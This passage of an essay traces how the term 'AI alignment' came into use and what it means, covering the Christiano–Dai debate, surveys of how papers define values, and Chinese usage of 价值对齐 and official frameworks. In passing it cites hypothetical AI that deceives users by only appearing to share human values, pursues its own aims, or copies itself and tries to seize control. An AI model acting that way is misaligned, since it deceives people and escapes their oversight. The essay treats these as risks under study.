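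Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, raised another objection, that the narrow definition leaves out problems he considers urgent, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. An AI that is trying to help could still give people power faster than their moral judgement can keep up, or give them persuasive but wrong moral arguments when asked. Dai also thought MIRI's broader meaning should have priority because it came first.

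Christiano replied that the broad definition covers too much. An AI that predicts the world better will usually produce better outcomes, so making AI more capable would seem to count as alignment research. But he conceded part of Dai's point. He had defended his own definition partly by saying the problems it left out were much less urgent, and he wrote that he shouldn't have, because it is bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication.

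Christiano seems to be right that a field needs a narrower subject than good outcomes. But his definition has a drawback, since someone who hears that an AI is "aligned" may well assume that it is safe for everyone. He has also used the word more broadly. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated note about research funding, he uses it to mean building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests", which would rule out the factory owner's assistant.

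### How the short form spread

The short name spread mostly in 2018. According to Dalrymple, Christiano's blog was still called *AI Control* in 2016 but had become *AI Alignment* by 2018. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, started the *Alignment Newsletter* in April 2018, and Dalrymple thinks the short name took off with it. In July the team behind LessWrong announced a trial version of the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research. According to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, reported the full launch on 29 October. Newcomers would meet the field under its new name, since Habryka said a core goal of the forum was to make it easier for new people to start doing alignment research.

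Wikipedia adopted "alignment" later. In April 2020, its article was still about the "AI control problem", and an editor suggested on the talk page (now *Talk:AI alignment*) that its section on "motivation control" be renamed "alignment". That August, an editor who had worked in four AI safety labs wrote there that "AI alignment" was now the preferred term, and another replied that peer-reviewed papers and books contained little about it. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out two months later. The editors renamed the whole article between January 2021 and June 2022.

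The word's associations have changed since then. In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a former research director at the UK's AI Security Institute recalls that "alignment" used to be the more specific term for work on the risk of AI destroying humanity, while "safety" also covered work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. More recently, a researcher told the writer, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The writer thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

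The term "value alignment" survives as the name of one part of the larger field, much as Yudkowsky arranged it. Language Log's *Alignment*, a July 2025 blog post, reprints the AAAI's call for papers for a special track on AI alignment. "Value alignment and reward modeling" is one of eight topics in the call, alongside others such as interpretability, governance and security. The track's title omits "value", but the call describes the whole track's purpose as ensuring that the goals and actions of AI systems "are aligned with human values".

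### What researchers mean by it

In *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (December 2018), Carroll found no single accepted definition of "AI alignment", though Christiano's had gained some ground. Carroll nevertheless argued that all the approaches in the survey could be written as versions of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

The longer phrase, "value alignment", is no clearer. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found their definitions "diverse and often shallow", when they gave one at all. Some defined value alignment as coordinating objective functions, which the reviewers attributed to the influence of CIRL. Others stated a broad goal without saying how to reach it, and one paper defined it in terms of preferences between norms. McKinlay and colleagues propose defining value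 alignment as an ongoing process between humans and machines, which must put abstract values into practice in different settings while balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. This differs greatly from Russell's problem of getting the objective right, and it has no obvious point at which the problem would be solved.

Their search covered only computer science papers in English up to November 2023, so it missed philosophy and law, as well as most work on recent language models. One person did all the coding, and coded only 85 of the papers in full. But the way they chose papers makes the main finding more convincing. They screened for articles that both tried to define value alignment and discussed its challenges, so their sample should have had better definitions than the literature as a whole.

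Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, asked what researchers mean by "values" in particular. In their 94 papers, they found that:

- 79% neither defined nor described values;
- 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% based values on principles;
- 91% did not identify any particular group of people whose values the AI should follow.

OpenAI's "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" was an exception. It said that the training aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, "mostly our labelers and researchers", and not with any broader notion of human values.

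The second figure partly reflects how Smart and colleagues found their papers. They began with four influential papers on training language models or other agents on human feedback or preferences, collected 576 papers that cited them, and narrowed these down by citation count and relevance. Papers that build on preference training will tend to treat values as preferences. The figure is good evidence about that line of research, which matters a great deal because companies use its methods to train chatbots, but it may not hold for alignment research in general.

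The first figure is less reliable. Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 75% of the time on whether it defined values. If each had answered "no" at random for 79% of the papers, they would have agreed about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21²). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.22 for this question. It was 0.30 for whether a paper stated whose values it meant, and 0.47 for whether it treated values as preferences or principles. The annotators resolved only some disagreements by discussion. Most of these papers probably don't define values, but the share may not be close to 79%.

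Some papers may also have had no need to specify values. Smart and colleagues quote *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* as saying that its approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". This is consistent in a paper that defines alignment by the user's intentions, because the user supplies the values. The omission is harder to excuse in a paper that promises to align AI with the values of humanity.

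## How is the term used in Chinese, and does it mean the same there?

The usual Chinese term, 价值对齐 (jiàzhí duìqí), is a word-for-word translation of "value alignment", and Chinese authors define it much as English-speaking authors do. But they mostly use "value" in its moral sense, not in Russell's sense of whatever a person prefers. Chinese academic journals were using the term regularly by 2024, but it is not known who used it first.

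### The words

价值 (jiàzhí) means value or worth, and like the English word it can apply to a house or to a friendship. Adding 观 (guān), "view" or "outlook", gives 价值观 (jiàzhíguān), the values that a person or a society holds. 对齐 (duìqí) means to line things up, as a word processor does with text. Chinese authors and translators have used at least five terms for the subject:

| Chinese | Pronunciation | Literal meaning |
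|---|---|---|
| 价值对齐 | jiàzhí duìqí | value alignment |
| 价值观对齐 | jiàzhíguān duìqí | alignment of values that someone holds |
| 人工智能对齐 | réngōng zhìnéng duìqí | AI alignment |
| 人机对齐 | rénjī duìqí | human–machine alignment |
| 价值归属 | jiàzhí guīshǔ | value belonging |

Chinese could in principle settle the ambiguity in "value" that bothered Russell. 价值 can include how much someone wants a pizza, while 价值观 normally doesn't. A careful writer could use 价值对齐 for a machine that learns what people prefer, and 价值观对齐 for one that follows their moral outlook.

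In practice, writers mix the two terms. Jin and Liu (2025) use 价值观对齐 in the subtitle of their psychology paper *由“心”及“智”* (roughly, "from mind to intelligence"). They use 价值对齐 in a section heading, then 价值观对齐 in the first subheading under it. They define 价值观对齐 more broadly than its wording suggests, as guiding AI by the goals, preferences or moral principles that a person or group has set.

Other authors use the shorter term and explain it with the longer word. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, define 价值对齐 as keeping an AI's operation and decisions consistent with human 价值观. The Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, 《AI新生》 (2020), keeps Russell's word "preferences", translated as 偏好 (piānhào), in his principles for designing machines. But Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, quotes those principles and then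 moves from preferences to values within one sentence, concluding that a machine which keeps learning about human preferences would bring "machine values" into line with human values. He also gives the machine values of its own, which is the misreading that Bensinger thought the English phrase invited.

### When 价值对齐 became standard

An undated bilingual copy of the 2017 *Asilomar AI Principles* on a Shanghai Jiao Tong University website does not use 对齐. It translates the title "Value Alignment" as 价值归属, and the question of which values AI should be aligned with becomes one about which system of values it should "belong to". The translator either didn't know 价值对齐 or didn't consider it the established term. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017) also has no word for alignment, but this is less informative because the English letter asked only that AI systems do what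 we want.

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out in Chinese in 2023 as 《人机对齐》, "Human–Machine Alignment". Sun and Wang cite at least five articles from the following year, in four academic journals, that have 价值对齐 ("value alignment") in their titles. They chose these articles because they were writing about value alignment, so we can't tell from their list how many other authors preferred a different term. But the journals cover journalism and ethics as well as the philosophy of science, and editors seldom put a term in a title unless they expect readers to recognise it.

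Computer scientists also use a shorter name, 人工智能对齐. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Peking University survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), uses this name and defines the field as making AI behave consistently with human intentions and values. It lists four aims: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Ethics is thus only one part of the field, much as it was for MIRI when it dropped "value" from the English name.

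The term 价值对齐 may be several years older than the 2024 articles. Any Chinese subtitles for Russell's 2017 TED talk would have required a translation of "value alignment", as would any Chinese reports on a 2022 *Science Robotics* paper about two-way value alignment between humans and robots.

### Xia's "value symbiosis"

Xia, a philosopher at Beijing Normal University, proposes replacing value alignment with 价值共生 (jiàzhí gòngshēng), "value symbiosis". He points out that an AI can fail to do what we want for two opposite reasons. It may be too stupid to see past the literal words of an instruction, or it may understand them perfectly and follow its own aims. He reserves "value alignment" for the first problem and counts King Midas and the paper-clip maximiser as examples. The stupid machine lacks the common sense of a person who, when asked to fetch water, knows without being told not to flood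 the house.

The stupid machine lacks common sense. Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia doubts that current training methods can supply it, because much of common sense is skill that nobody has written down, such as how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Even a machine that had all the facts would still have to work out which ones mattered. Xia illustrates this with Daniel Dennett's story of a robot that has to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same cart, so the robot wheels out both. An improved robot stops to work out the consequences of moving the cart, including what will happen to the colour of the room, and the bomb goes off while it is still thinking. A third robot also runs out of time, because it is busy sorting the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones.

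People manage better, Xia argues, because they have vulnerable bodies, whose needs tell them what matters. An AI would need a fragile body as well, and would then form its own values from experience. Those values might be hostile to humans, and designers could no longer simply write in better ones. Xia therefore suggests two principles for designing such machines:

- **Mutual benefit:** humans and machines should each gain from the other's existence. Machines might prefer to live in deserts, for instance, and depend on electricity that people generate.
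- **Mutual recognition:** each side should respect the other's values for their own sake, because people fight over religion and politics as well as over resources.

The argument about common sense is less convincing now that language models, which have no bodies, routinely infer what a request leaves unsaid. Russell's argument also didn't depend on misunderstanding. A machine built to maximise paper clips could know exactly what its designers meant and still make paper clips, because that is its objective. It fits neither of Xia's cases, because it isn't stupid and didn't choose its own aims.

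Symbiosis has a different weakness. Somebody would have to make a superintelligent machine prefer deserts and respect people, and shaping a machine's preferences is the value alignment problem again. Xia also says that the machine must not become more general than humans, which is hard to reconcile with superintelligence. He declines to say which approach is better because they suit different stages of technology, and he expects the solution to each problem to create another.

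### Alignment in reverse

Sun and Wang, of Southeast University in Nanjing, worry that people will start adjusting their values to suit AI. They call this 逆向价值对齐 (nìxiàng jiàzhí duìqí), "reverse value alignment". They credit Russell with introducing value alignment in 2014 and blame the reversal on how people have pursued alignment. In their view, designers treat AI as a neutral tool until someone adds values to it, although its training data and design carry values from the start. They say designers also believe they control systems whose workings they can't see.

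Sun and Wang expect the reversal to happen in three stages. First, people lower their guard because they are deceived, either by an AI that only appears to share human values or by a company that markets an untested product as ethical. Next, people hand over authority. They learn to phrase questions the way the machine handles best, come to think in its terms and consult it on moral matters. Finally, society gives priority to machine-like thinking and neglects whatever can't be computed. Sun and Wang compare this to Hegel's account of a master who comes to depend on his slave.

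The second stage is the most plausible, but the way people word their prompts is weak evidence about their values. Sun and Wang concede that nobody has established whether AI has values. If it doesn't, users may be absorbing the outlook of the company that trained the system, and "reverse alignment" would be a misleading name for one group of people influencing another. The worry is still serious for Russell's proposal, because a machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour, while also affecting that behaviour, might do well by making people easier to please.

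Sun and Wang's remedy is to treat humans and AI as equal subjects, at least in theory, and to give AI a body and a limited lifespan. A "decay function" could gradually reduce a model's performance until the model stopped working, and designers would also cap its computing power and social influence. These limits might well be useful, but they fit awkwardly with equality because humans would decide how long the AI lasts.

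### Is value alignment a pseudo-concept?

Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent Research Institute, argued in an article from about 2024 that value alignment should be seen "from a developmental perspective". In a 2026 essay, Wang takes back this defence and calls value alignment a pseudo-concept. Zilan Qian published an AI-generated English translation of the essay.

Wang argues that aligning AI with human values would require three things that don't exist: stable values to copy, somebody entitled to speak for humanity, and influence that runs only from people to machines. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Wang holds that ultimate values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so training on human ratings distorts them. Nobody has been elected to speak for humanity, and a few companies on the American West Coast write values for everyone else, which Wang calls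 "value ghostwriting". Wang also argues that AI changes the values it is supposed to learn, citing an MIT Media Lab study of 4,200 long-term users whose ideas of good writing grew more alike, and closer to the style of AI, over 18 months. Wang gives no title or authors for the study, so it is hard to check.

Wang would replace alignment with public deliberation and require companies to disclose who drafted the values for their systems, who else took part, and how they settle conflicts between principles.

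Wang is right that humanity isn't a single subject, and Qian agrees, though Qian finds the essay too harsh on alignment researchers. But Wang's point is an objection to companies that claim to speak for everyone, and the concept of value alignment doesn't depend on that claim. The problem arises even with one owner and one robot, and Russell rejects the idea of a universal set of values. Public deliberation wouldn't remove the problem either, because engineers would still have to make an AI behave as the public had agreed it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and they regard this as a way of doing alignment. Wang's demand for disclosure is a good one whether or not we keep the concept.

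In *The goal of AI value alignment*, Gan and Peng (2026) address the question of whose values AI should follow. They choose the values that all of humanity shares, and among these "natural justice", which they consider the only moral law that really exists. An agent following it treats similar encounters as rounds of one endless game. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards rewards or punishes what others do, but if it cheated in the previous round, it makes amends. This answer to Wang's question is definite but narrow. It covers how a machine should treat partners who can reciprocate, but offers little guidance on how much risk a self-driving car should take or what anyone owes to a baby.

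These authors are too few to represent Chinese opinion, and they disagree with each other. Their arguments also aren't distinctively Chinese, since Xia relies on Dreyfus and Dennett, Sun and Wang on Hegel, and Wang Huanchao on Berlin. Xia also cites a 2024 English-language article by Friederich that recommends symbiosis instead of alignment.

### Official texts

Chinese officials have more often asked for AI to be "controllable". A government expert committee did so in 2019, in principles translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). The Cyberspace Administration of China did so in 2025, in a statement quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

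The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), published by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, does not list value alignment as a risk, but it includes many of the same concerns under other names. Its "ethical risks" include an AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans, which is close to the second difficulty in Russell's Edge essay. TC260 also lists threats to "ideological security" and warns that AI can "shape public values", a concern much like Sun and Wang's.

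The second version of the framework came out on 15 September 2025. The government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies, according to *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). China Daily (2025) reported that a new addendum on trustworthy AI requires "ultimate human control and value alignment". The term had therefore entered official use by then, at least in English, but the English wording doesn't show whether the Chinese text uses 价值对齐 or 价值观对齐.

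The phrase doesn't specify whose values officials have in mind, but the context gives some indication. China Daily quoted Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as saying that the framework aims to keep technology under human control and protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) likewise found growing concern about loss of control, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't mention alignment, but they require providers to uphold state-endorsed "core socialist values".

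Officials therefore seem to use the term for a mixture of ethical norms, human control and the state's own priorities. This differs greatly from Russell's focus on each person's preferences. TC260 treats profiling users' preferences as a danger in its 2024 framework, and calls for strict measures against its abuse.
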